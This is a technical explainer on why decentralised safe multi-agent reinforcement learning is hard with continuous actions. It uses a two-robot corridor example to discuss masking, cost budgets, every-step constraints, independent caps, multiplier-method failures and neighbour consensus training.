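# Why decentralised safe multi-agent reinforcement learning struggles with continuous actions

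## Learning agents, continuous actions and a two-robot example

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs or machines, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its uses include robot teams, drone swarms and traffic with several self-driving cars. In these settings, one collision can destroy a machine or injure a person, so a good average result is not enough. Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning therefore adds limits that the agents must respect while pursuing their task. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes safety for a single agent as relatively well studied and safety for several agents as a young field with many open problems.

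The problem is harder when agents must act on local information, with no central controller. It is also harder when their actions are real numbers, such as speeds, forces or steering angles, instead of items on a list.

### How an agent learns

An agent is a learning decision-maker. At each time step it receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The environment is everything outside the agent that produces these responses. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action or a probability distribution over actions. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Many methods also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward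 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its full value.

A value function V(s) gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from situation s if it keeps to its policy. A close relative, Q(s, a), gives the expected total if the agent first takes action a and only then returns to its policy. The difference between them is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If a robot's expected total reward is 10 from its current state and 12 if it speeds up first, speeding up has an advantage of 2.

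Policy-gradient training uses the advantage to improve the policy directly. It changes the weights θ of the policy network in small steps, so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so. The direction of each step is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a) ]

where J is the expected total reward, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and E is an average over the situations and actions that the policy produces. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the agent acts, records what happened and averages over the record. The advantage needs an estimate too. In the common actor-critic design, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lays out, a second network called the critic learns V. After each step, the quantity r + γV(s′) − V(s),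 where r is the reward and s′ the next situation, serves as a sample of the advantage. An agent of this kind finds out that an action is bad mostly by taking it, or by taking one like it, which is awkward when the bad action is a crash.

Three algorithms recur in the literature on safe agents:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method that clips its updates so that the new policy stays close to the old one.
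- MAPPO, its multi-agent version, trains each agent's policy with PPO and uses a critic that takes in information from all the agents during training.
- MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) trains policies that each output one definite continuous action, with the help of critics that take in the observations and actions of all agents.

Amato notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, though MADDPG's idea of a centralised critic spread through the field.

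With several agents, the environment responds to the joint action, which is the set of actions all agents take at one time step. To any one agent, the others look like part of the environment, and they keep changing because they are learning too. For example, speeding up may have an advantage of 2 while the robot ahead is slow, but that estimate becomes wrong once the robot ahead learns to go faster.

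### Two robots in a corridor

Two robots face each other in a narrow corridor. Each picks a forward speed between 0 and 1 metre per second for the next second, a1 for the first robot and a2 for the second. They close the gap at the sum of their speeds and have one metre to spare, so the next second is safe only if a1 + a2 ≤ 1.

```
 a2
1.0 +-------------------+
    | \                 |
    |   \               |
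    |     \   unsafe    |
    |       \           |
0.5 |         \         |
    |           \       |
    |    safe     \     |
    |               \   |
    |                 \ |
0.0 +-------------------+
    0        0.5       1.0  a1
```

The square contains every possible joint action. The safe ones form the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), including its sloping edge, and cover half of the square.

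The first robot's safe speeds run from 0 to 1 − a2, so the upper limit depends on the second robot's choice. If the first robot moves at 0.7 and the second at 0.2, the sum is 0.9 and the pair is safe. If the second robot moves at 0.5 instead, the sum is 1.2 and the robots use up more than their spare metre. Only standing still is safe for the first robot whatever the second does. A designer could cap both robots at 0.5, but this would rule out safe pairs such as (0.7, 0.2).

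In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) attribute the main difficulty of guaranteeing safety among decentralised agents to this dependence of a limit on several agents, combined with the other agents' changing policies. Their test is similar to the corridor example but larger. Three simulated agents move in a plane and each chooses two accelerations, so a joint action consists of six numbers, and the program checks six collision limits. The six-dimensional safe region cannot be drawn on paper, but the same question arises for each agent.

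### What continuous actions change

Suppose first that the robots can choose only among three speeds: 0, 0.5 and 1. There are nine joint actions, six of them safe, and a designer can list them all. If the first robot learns that the second will move at 0.5, it can rule out speed 1 and choose between 0 and 0.5.

Researchers call this masking. The policy network produces a score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes how the mask leaves the score of a permitted action unchanged and pushes the score of a forbidden one towards minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The softmax then rescales the remaining probabilities. If the three speeds had probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the mask removes the last, the first two rise to 0.4 and 0.6.

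Masking takes little computation and does not harm learning. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proved that the gradient remains a valid policy gradient after masking. In its experiments, masking kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, whereas the usual alternative, a negative reward for each invalid action, sometimes left the agent struggling to find even its first reward. Decentralised agents still use masking. In *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (Rogalski and Welikala, 2026), agents patrol a network of points, and safety means that no point goes unvisited for too long. Each agent sets to zero the probability of moving to points that it cannot reach or that it estimates need attention less urgently. It can do this alone because it chooses from a short list of neighbouring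 points.

A speed anywhere between 0 and 1 has no such list, because there are infinitely many options. The policy typically describes them with a bell curve with a mean and a spread. To forbid some of them, the designer has to describe the permitted actions as a shape and then fit the curve to that shape. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents three ways of doing this for a single agent. All three require a convex shape, one without dents or holes, whose centre and boundary points a computer can find.

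Their "ray mask" moves each proposed action straight towards the centre of the permitted set, scaling its distance from the centre so that an action at the edge of the full range lands on the edge of the permitted set. If the second robot is certain to move at 0.4, the first robot's permitted speeds run from 0 to 0.6, centred on 0.3. A proposal of 1 then becomes 0.6, and a proposal of 0.7 becomes about 0.47.

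The "distributional mask" is the closest match to the discrete trick because it sets the probability density to zero outside the permitted set. The resulting density has no closed formula, so Stolz and colleagues draw actions from it with a random walk of N³ steps for an action with N components. They also treat one term of the gradient as a constant because they cannot compute it for the shapes they use. The discrete trick needed only one adjustment per score. On four control tasks, agents trained with any of the three masks learned faster and ended with higher rewards than agents trained without one. But each mask requires a known permitted set, and in the corridor the first robot cannot work out that set without knowing a2.

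Continuous actions also rule out the simplest way of finding the best action. Deep Q-networks, a well-known family of methods for discrete actions, output an estimated value for every action, and the agent picks the action with the largest value. This doesn't work with infinitely many actions because they can't all be listed and compared, and Sheebaelhamd and colleagues call explicit maximisation over continuous actions intractable. MADDPG instead computes how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, and shifts the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. This can lead to an action that is better than similar actions but not the best overall.

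Dividing the range of speeds into steps would work for the corridor. Eleven speeds per robot, from 0 to 1 in tenths, give 121 joint actions, of which 66 are safe. But the number of actions grows quickly for more complex machines. A robot arm with six joints and eleven settings per joint has about 1.8 million actions, and two such arms have more than three trillion joint actions. Coarse steps also lose precision, since a robot limited to tenths cannot choose 0.65 when its partner moves at 0.35. Stolz and colleagues warn that discretising a continuous system might prevent an agent from learning the best policy.

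The last change is in how agents explore. A discrete agent can pick at random from its permitted list. A continuous agent usually adds random noise to its action, as in MADDPG, or samples from the bell curve, as PPO does with continuous actions. Neither method by itself keeps the robots' combined actions inside the triangle. If both robots intend to move at 0.5, their combined action is exactly on the triangle's edge, and any two random changes with a positive sum push it outside.

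### Three meanings of "decentralised"

"Decentralised" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they differ in how much one robot can find out about the other.

In centralised training with decentralised execution, agents share information while they learn, then each acts on its own observations. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, lists what agents may share during training: the full state of the environment, one another's actions, or a common critic. In the corridor example, a simulator could feed both robots' speeds to one critic over thousands of practice runs. Once deployed, the first robot has only its own sensors and the policy it learned. According to the survey, training still depends on central infrastructure, which some settings cannot provide.

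**Execution with messages.** Agents may also communicate with their neighbours while they act. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes its policies as decentralised and locally executable, although each depends explicitly on what neighbouring agents observe. With a radio link, the second robot could announce a speed of 0.3 and the first could safely choose 0.7, provided the message is accurate and arrives on time.

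In **local training**, the agents both learn and act without a central trainer. Jiang, Su and Lu (2024) report in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have not studied this setting thoroughly, because it is hard to design algorithms that reach the best joint policy when agents lack information about one another. Rogalski and Welikala adopt the strictest version, in which agents may not share information during or after training.

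A looser version of local training lets neighbours exchange messages while they learn. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler, 2025) presents algorithms for continuous actions with and without such communication. Each agent keeps its own record of observations and rewards, and learns stand-in policies that predict the other agents' actions from its own observations. In two of the variants, neighbours also share their critics' weights during training, or pull those weights closer together. No agent communicates during execution. Each critic still learns from the actions that all the agents actually took, so a robot in the corridor would have to find out its partner's speed after every training step. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, ordinary MADDPG with its central critics had a higher final score with two or three agents, while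 with four or five the local versions reached about the same score sooner. The task penalised collisions only through the reward, so the results provide little evidence about keeping a strict limit.

Most methods labelled "decentralised" belong to the first kind. Amato calls centralised training with decentralised execution the most common approach, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* calls it the dominant one. Amato also classes as centralised training some methods that others call decentralised. These include methods in which agents take turns to learn, because this requires coordination that they will not have later.

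The label "decentralised" can even cover a system with a central component that operates while the agents act. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues describe their system as decentralised, and each policy takes in only its own agent's state. However, a central safety layer then collects all the proposed actions and computes the nearest joint action that meets an approximate version of the limits. In the corridor, such a layer would change the proposal (0.7, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). This calculation requires both proposed speeds, and a robot with only its own sensors has access only to its own speed.

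## Stating the safety limit

A safety layer like the one Sheebaelhamd and colleagues built needs the limit written as a formula, which a designer has to choose first. The choice matters because the same policy can meet one version of the limit and break another.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

Most work on safe multi-agent learning starts from a constrained Markov game, which Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, define for agents that cooperate. It consists of:

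- a set of agents, the possible states of the environment and the possible joint actions
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action
- a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ
- a reward that all the agents share
- safety costs, which are numbers separate from the reward that measure how unsafe a step was
- a budget for each cost, which is the most expected total cost that the agents may incur.

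Gu and colleagues give every agent its own costs and budgets. With a single cost c and a single budget d for the whole team, the task is to find the joint policy π that

maximises J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

where s_t is the state and a_t the joint action at step t. The average E runs over starting states, the policies' random choices and chance events in the environment. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, this expected-cost limit is the most common kind in the literature. It can also express a risk of failure. If c is 1 when the system enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, J_C is roughly the discounted probability of failure.

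An every-step constraint is stricter. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, give each agent i a function h_i of its own observation o_i, which is positive when the agent is unsafe. The limit is then

h_i(o_i) ≤ 0 for every agent at every step.

They also show how to turn this into a budget by setting the cost to max{0, h}, which is zero when the agent is safe and equals the size of the violation otherwise. Because this cost is never negative, its total can be zero only if it is zero at every step.

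### One set of runs under three limits

Suppose two robots must stay at least 1 metre apart, so h = 1 − gap. Their policy produces only the following four runs, which are equally likely and three steps long.

| Run | Gap at each step (m) | h at each step | Total of max{0, h} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, 1.5, 2.0 | −1.0, −0.5, −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8, 1.4, 1.6 | −0.8, −0.4, −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5, 1.2, 1.9 | −0.5, −0.2, −0.9 | 0 |
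| 4 | 1.3, 0.8, 1.1 | −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.2 |

Without discounting, the expected cost is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. The policy therefore meets an expected-cost limit with a budget of 0.1, but not one with a budget of zero. It also breaks the every-step limit at the second step of run 4.

The budget of 0.1 also permits much worse behaviour. If the robots touched for one step in every tenth run, with h = 1, and otherwise kept their distance, the expected cost without discounting would be exactly 0.1. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a one-step collision at step 300 adds only about 0.05 to the expected cost, so the robots could collide at that step in every run and stay within the budget.

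*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) leaves out the discount on its safety cost for this reason, so that a violation counts the same whenever it happens. The cost at each step is the amount by which the violation exceeds the worst one so far in the run. If the violations in a run are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the costs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which add up to the worst violation of 0.3. A budget on this cost limits the worst violation only on average over runs, and it doesn't distinguish a short violation from a long one of the same size.

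*MDPO* (2026) uses the same construction and shows that a cap on the expected peak must be at most (1 − γ) times the discounted budget to guarantee that budget too. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 10, a cap of 0.1 is enough, because the discount factors of all future steps add up to 100. Meeting the budget does not guarantee the cap, since a policy could use up the whole budget in one dangerous step.

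### Why averaging h is not enough

If the every-step condition has to hold only on average, as E[h] ≤ 0, slack in the safe steps can cancel a violation. In the four runs above, the twelve values of h average about −0.51, so the policy passes easily despite the violation in run 4.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out this problem for a more elaborate per-state condition in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*. The condition comes from a control barrier function, which marks a safe region and limits how fast the system may approach its edge. They solve the problem by averaging max{0, violation} and requiring the result to be zero. Safe steps then contribute zero instead of a negative number, so they cannot cancel a violation.

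Suppose violations occur with probability ε greater than zero. The average of max{0, violation} is then ε times the average size of those violations, so it is also greater than zero. In the example, ε is 1/12 and the violation is 0.2, which gives an average of about 0.017. If the average is zero, violations must therefore have probability zero, and the condition holds "almost surely", meaning with probability 1.

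The proof concerns the exact average over the states the policy visits. Training only estimates this average from a limited number of runs, and a rare violation may not appear in any of them. Zhang and So's group acknowledge that the condition is hard to meet at all states in practice with learning.

### Individual and team constraints

A limit may apply to each agent separately or to the team as a whole. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, set the two side by side:

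- individual constraint: agent i has a cost c_i(s, a_i), which depends on the state and its own action, and its own budget
- team constraint: the team has one cost c(s, a), which depends on the state and the joint action, and one budget.

In the corridor, a cap of 0.5 on each robot's speed is an individual constraint, and a1 + a2 ≤ 1 is a team constraint. Aydeniz and colleagues argue that safety among cooperating agents is a team concern, because a collision between two agents can make the whole team fail.

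Gu and colleagues use individual costs. They assume that an action has only a local effect at first and that other agents may suffer the consequences later. In their example, a car runs a red light, which may not put other cars at immediate risk of hitting pedestrians but can soon make the traffic dangerous. In this model, agents affect one another's total costs only through the states that follow their actions.

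Gu and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much an agent's expected cost can rise after an update. One part of the bound depends on the agent's own new policy, and the other on how much all the agents' policies have changed. If every agent changes its policy only slightly, each can therefore check its own costs without knowing the others' new policies.

The assumption fails in the corridor because a speed of 0.7 may be safe or unsafe for the first robot, depending on the second robot's speed. No function of the state and the first robot's action alone can therefore give the right cost. A designer could assign the cost one step later, when the violation is visible in the robots' positions. The cost would then fit the formula, but both robots would receive the same cost, with no indication of whose speed was too high.

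Zheng and colleagues note that earlier multi-agent work generally assumes separate costs, and they test three tasks that naturally suit a shared cost. In one, three agents push a package around obstacles. The limit applies to the distance between the package and the obstacles, and the package's path depends on all three forces. In another, six regions of a road network send traffic through a common centre, which may hold at most about 8,786 vehicles. How many cars one region can safely release depends on how many the other five release.

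The remaining task requires four moving agents to keep a communication network connected. At every step, the longest link in the shortest set of links that joins them all must be no more than 3.325 metres. Whether one agent's move is safe can therefore depend on how the others move. Suppose the agents form a line with 3 metres between neighbours. If only the last agent moves 0.5 metres outwards, its link grows to 3.5 metres and exceeds the limit. If its neighbour also moves 0.25 metres in the same direction, the two affected links are both 3.25 metres, which is within the limit.

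An every-step limit on local observations has a related weakness. An agent can measure the distance to its nearest neighbour with its own sensors, so h_i(o_i) ≤ 0 can describe a collision limit. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control (2026)* also defines its constraints on local observations. But an agent cannot control the distance to its neighbour alone, because the neighbour moves too. It may be unable even to measure the state of the network. Without messages, an agent at one end of a long line cannot tell that a link at the other end has broken.

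### Safe now, but too late to brake

So far the corridor robots could pick any speed at any moment. Real robots need time to slow down, so a state can meet the limit now and still make a later violation unavoidable. The robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* defines the states in its title as those from which a collision eventually follows, whatever the system does.

Suppose each robot moves at 1 metre per second, can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, and must stay at least 0.5 metres from the other. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, give the condition for two robots that approach each other and both brake as hard as they can:

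gap − (closing speed)² / (2 × combined braking) ≥ safe distance

The closing speed is 2 metres per second and the combined braking is 1 metre per second squared, so the robots need 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. To also keep the safe distance of 0.5 metres, they need a gap of 2.5 metres. If the gap is 1.5 metres, they are still a metre further apart than the safe distance, but they can't avoid a collision by braking. Even if both brake immediately, they collide after one second at a closing speed of 1 metre per second.

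The gap they need also depends on whether both robots react:

| Speed of each robot (m/s) | Gap needed if both brake (m) | Gap needed if only one reacts (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2.0 | 8.5 | 16.5 |

In the last column, the reacting robot must stop and then reverse until it backs away as fast as the other one advances. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, as *The region of inevitable collision* also describes. At 1 metre per second, any gap between 2.5 and 4.5 metres is safe only if both robots cooperate. The condition in *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions (2024)* is more cautious than that of Wang and colleagues because it includes only one vehicle's maximum braking effort.

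Most systems have no such simple formula. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, instead use a safety value function, which scores a state by the worst moment that follows from it under a given joint policy. In simplified form, with positive h meaning unsafe, it is

V_h(s) = the largest value of h from state s onwards

With h = 0.5 − gap, robots 1.5 metres apart currently have h = −1. Even under full braking, the gap falls to 0, so V_h is 0.5 and they can no longer stay safe. At a gap of 3 metres, full braking leaves 1 metre between them, so V_h is −0.5. If they kept driving instead, V_h would be positive there too. The states with V_h ≤ 0 form a controlled invariant set, meaning that a system that starts inside it and follows the policy stays inside it.

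Outside the largest such set, no policy can meet an every-step limit, so the problem of maximising reward within the limit has no solution. Li and Azizan therefore have agents in those states minimise violations and ignore the reward. An expected-cost limit can look achievable even when some runs start in those states. If one run in twenty does so and incurs a cost of 1 for a collision, those runs add 0.05 to the expected cost, which is still below a limit of 0.1.

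The boundary is hard to find in general. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most methods for approximating the set of inevitable collision states are either too conservative or fail to guarantee safety.

### Choosing a formulation

An expected-cost limit suits quantities that add up over time and can occasionally run high, such as energy use, wear or communication load. It also has the best-developed theory. Kushwaha and colleagues describe how linear programming can find the best policy exactly for a small problem with known probabilities. Where chance makes some failures unavoidable, as in landing a spacecraft, a cap on the probability of failure is more realistic than a ban on failure.

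If rare but severe outcomes matter most, a designer can limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost in the worst share of runs. In the example, the worst quarter is one run of the four, and its cost is 0.2, four times the overall average. But such limits often don't fit the standard methods for expected costs.

Every-step constraints suit cases where a single violation does lasting damage. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of collisions between vehicles, excessive torque in a robot's joints and excessive pressure in a chemical plant. These constraints are harder to satisfy, and the designer has to consider braking distances and starting states as well as the limit. Large random disturbances can make it impossible to guarantee that the constraints are met.

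With a zero budget, a designer can pursue nearly the same goal using tools made for expected costs, but common training methods tend to become unstable. This approach also discards information, because the cost max{0, h} is zero whether the robots are 1.01 or 5 metres apart, while h itself shows how close they are to the limit.

The choice between individual and team constraints depends partly on scale. Aydeniz and colleagues explain that an agent can estimate an individual cost from local information, so the estimator doesn't grow with the team, but the missing information can hurt performance. A team cost usually allows better estimates, but the estimator's input grows with every added agent. A designer can also combine the two. In SafeDiSTL, for example, individual constraints can have their own penalties in addition to the penalty for the shared limit.

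## Deciding what each agent may know

Once the limit is written as a formula, the designer can list the quantities in it and check which of them each agent can measure. In the corridor, neither robot can measure the other's speed. An agent must receive a missing quantity in a message, estimate it from earlier observations, or assume the worst case. Assuming the worst case needs no radio and no training, but it rules out many safe actions.

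### The price of independence

Suppose the corridor robots can neither communicate nor sense each other's speed, and a1 + a2 ≤ 1 must hold every second. Each robot then needs a set of speeds that it may use whatever the other does. Let b1 and b2 be the highest speeds in the first and second robots' sets. Both robots may pick their highest speeds in the same second, so the limit is guaranteed to hold only if b1 + b2 ≤ 1.

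The permitted joint actions now form a rectangle with sides b1 and b2. If the caps add up to the limit, b2 = 1 − b1 and the area is b1(1 − b1). This is largest at b1 = 0.5, where it equals 1/4. The safe triangle has an area of 1/2, so even the best pair of caps excludes half of the safe joint actions.

The loss grows with the team. If N robots share the limit a1 + … + aN ≤ 1, the safe region is the N-dimensional counterpart of the triangle, with a volume of 1/N!. The caps must again sum to 1, and the volume of the box they form is their product. That product is largest when every cap is 1/N, which makes it (1/N)^N. The share of safe joint actions that independent robots can keep is therefore

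(1/N)^N ÷ (1/N!) = N! / N^N

| Robots | Cap on each robot | Share of safe joint actions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.04% |

These illustrative figures apply to one simple limit, with all safe joint actions counted as equally useful. If all the robots want to go as fast as possible, equal caps don't reduce the team's total speed, because the speeds still add up to 1. The caps become a problem when the robots' needs differ. If one robot out of five has an urgent delivery, it could move at 1 while the other four wait, but a cap of 0.2 makes the delivery take five times as long.

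Information recovers some or all of this loss. If the first robot receives a prompt and reliable message about a2, the pair can reach every point in the triangle. An old message recovers less. Suppose the first robot knows only the other robot's speed one second ago, and the other robot can speed up by at most 0.1 per second. After a reading of 0.3, the first robot must allow for a current speed of 0.4, so it can safely go no faster than 0.6, instead of the 0.7 that an up-to-date reading of 0.3 would allow.

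A signal that both robots can see helps even if they exchange no messages. For example, if both can see which of them carries an urgent load, the designer can cap that robot's action at 0.9 and the other's at 0.1. The permitted actions still form a rectangle in each situation, but the rectangle now gives the robot with the urgent load a wider range.

Under a right-of-way rule, only the second robot needs to know the other's speed. The first robot picks any speed, and the second measures it and uses at most what is left of the limit. This also allows every pair of speeds in the triangle, but it puts the second robot at a disadvantage, because it can never move if the first always drives at 1.

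### Safe actions that change during training

A fixed cap stays valid however the other robots change, but a speed that a robot has learned to treat as safe may become unsafe. For example, the first robot might learn that 0.8 is safe while the second drives at 0.2. If the second then speeds up to 0.3, driving at 0.8 breaks the limit, even though the first robot has no record of that speed being dangerous. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

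Two robots can exceed a shared speed limit even if both check it before every change. Suppose their speeds may total at most 1 and both drive at 0.45. Each calculates that it has 0.1 to spare and speeds up by that amount, bringing the total to 1.1. Either change alone would have been safe. With N robots and a spare amount s, each could safely add only s/N without knowing what the others intend to do, which again divides the limit into equal caps.

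*Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in terms of policies. Each agent has a region of policies that meet its own limits, which differs from the joint safe region. An agent first has to give up some reward to enter its own region, and then has to account for the others' limits so that the team reaches the joint one. This is harder when an agent observes only part of the situation, because it then struggles to model how risk is spread over the joint actions, according to *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

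A designer can check for this failure after each update by comparing the safety cost that each agent predicted from its recorded data with the cost in fresh runs where all the agents use their updated policies. If every agent predicted a safe result but the fresh runs exceed the budget, more than one agent has probably used the same slack. Updating the agents one after another, so that each takes the earlier changes into account, avoids this problem but requires coordination during training.

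### Independent choices and the multiplier method

Missing information also affects a common way of training with a cost budget. A Lagrange multiplier λ is an adjustable weight on the safety cost, which rises while the agents exceed their budget and falls while they stay under it. The agents maximise

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where J is the expected reward, J_C the expected safety cost and d the budget. The original problem has the value P*, the best reward within the budget. It equals the maximum over policies of the minimum of L over λ ≥ 0, because for a policy that exceeds the budget, a large enough λ makes L as low as one likes. The multiplier method reverses the order. It looks for the λ at which the best achievable L is smallest, and this gives a value D*. D* is never below P*, and the two are equal if "strong duality" holds.

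Earlier work proved that strong duality holds for a single agent with expected-cost limits. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) proved that it can fail for several agents. The paper studies games with a "potential", which is one function that changes by exactly as much as any agent gains or loses when only that agent changes its policy. The simplest case is a team with a shared reward, where the potential is the expected reward.

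The failure occurs because agents acting separately also randomise separately. Suppose two robots carry a tank of hot liquid and each chooses to go fast or slow, with a cost budget of 0.1.

| Choice | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 3 | 1 |
| Both slow | 1 | 0 |
| One fast, one slow | 0 | 0 |

A central controller could make both robots go fast in 10% of runs and slow in the rest, for an expected cost of 0.1 and an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. Robots that choose independently can't match this. If each goes fast with a probability of about 0.32, both go fast in 10% of runs, but they choose different speeds in 43% of runs and the expected reward is only 0.77. Their best option within the budget is to always go slow, for a reward of 1.

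So P* is 1, while D* is 1.2, which the multiplier method reaches at λ = 2. At that weight, L is 1.2 whether both robots always go slow or both always go fast. L therefore doesn't favour the safe policy over the fast one, which incurs ten times the permitted cost. If λ is slightly below 2, always going fast gives a higher L, and if it is slightly above 2, always going slow does. A multiplier that adapts during training could therefore keep oscillating around 2 while the robots alternate between spilling in every run and never spilling. Shared randomness would solve the problem, because both robots could read the same random number before each run and go fast together in 10% of runs.

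In a longer example from Alatur and colleagues, two agents start in the same corner of a four-by-four grid and have six steps to reach a target worth 10, with smaller rewards on some other squares. Meeting on any square except the start and the target costs 1, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.1. Under one solution of the multiplier problem, the agents collide in every run. Under the method Alatur and colleagues propose, the second agent randomises between two routes and the agents collide with probability 0.1, so the expected cost is exactly at the limit.

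Their method, coordinate ascent, avoids a multiplier for the team as a whole:

1. The agents start from a joint policy that already meets the limits.
2. Each agent works out its best new policy within the limits while the others keep theirs fixed. This is an ordinary single-agent problem, for which strong duality holds.
3. The agents compare how much each would gain, and only the one with the largest gain changes its policy.
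4. They repeat this until no agent can gain more than a small tolerance.

The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do much better by changing only its own policy without breaking a limit. It need not be the best safe policy for the team. The procedure also depends on each intermediate policy being safe. If step 2 returns a policy that slightly exceeds the budget, the procedure can get stuck at an unsafe policy that is not an equilibrium.

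The guarantee covers finite-horizon problems whose states and actions fit in a table. Real-valued actions don't fit in one, and a neural network would solve step 2 only approximately. For every single-agent problem, a version that stays safe while learning an unknown environment needs a policy that meets the limit with some margin. The number of samples this version needs grows with 1/ε⁵, where ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance can require 32 times as much data. The agents must also take turns and compare gains, which Amato would class as centralised training.

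The theorem shows that failures exist, but not that they are common. Alatur and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which multiplier methods worked well for cooperative teams. Newer methods still use multipliers, including *Co2PO* (2026), which reports a "feasible return" that counts as zero whenever the expected cost exceeds the budget. The colliding pair in the grid would score zero on this measure, however much reward it collected. Continuous actions do not remove the need for independent random choices, because each robot samples from its own bell curve.

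### Agreeing with neighbours during training

Agents without a central trainer can share what they learn with their neighbours. *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents such a method, Safe Dec-PG, for teams in which each agent keeps its own rewards and safety costs private. The costs can depend on the agents' joint action, so the formulation allows team constraints such as the corridor limit.

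Each agent stores a copy of all the agents' policy parameters. In every training round, it averages its copy with its neighbours' copies and then takes a gradient step based on its own reward and cost. The agents also use the network to update a variable that approximates the gradient for the whole team. Each agent has its own multipliers for its own limits.

In a simple example of the averaging step, three agents in a line hold copies of a single parameter, with values 0, 0.3 and 0.9. A standard rule gives each link a weight of 1/3, so the first agent's copy becomes 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1. The second agent's copy becomes the average of all three, 0.4, and the third's becomes 0.7. After another round the copies are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their mean stays at 0.4, and the copies approach it even though the agents at the two ends never communicate directly.

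Lu and colleagues proved that Safe Dec-PG comes within ε of a first-order stationary point in a number of rounds that grows with 1/ε⁴. At such a point, small changes to the policies or multipliers bring no improvement. Better policies may exist elsewhere, and the theorem does not guarantee that the agents stay safe before they reach that point. Lu and colleagues also point out that with neural-network policies the gap between P* and D* is generally not zero, even with central training.

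In Safe Dec-PG's formulas, the agents have to agree on the full list of everyone's parameters. The list has a separate entry for each agent, so two neighbours can agree on it and still follow different policies. The formulas are therefore less restrictive than Zhao and colleagues suggest when they criticise the method for forcing neighbours to share parameters, which can lead to worse policies. Liu and colleagues repeat this criticism. However, every agent does have to store and transmit the whole team's parameters.

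A more serious restriction for the corridor is that Safe Dec-PG assumes every agent observes the full state and the other agents' actions, and keeps only rewards and costs private. It can therefore help a robot that does not know what its partner counts as dangerous, but not one that cannot measure its partner's speed. The method can in principle handle continuous actions, because its gradient formula requires only the probability or probability density of each action.

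Agents share less in *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), where neighbours average the parameters of their critics but keep their policies private. The method is meant for goals that a plain sum of rewards cannot express, such as avoiding risk, and its experiments include safe navigation. The number of steps grows as 1/ε^2.5 if neighbours exchange parameters once per policy update, and as 1/ε² if they do so several times. Here too, every agent sees the full state and the joint action, and the theory assumes finite sets of both.

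### Leaving out distant agents

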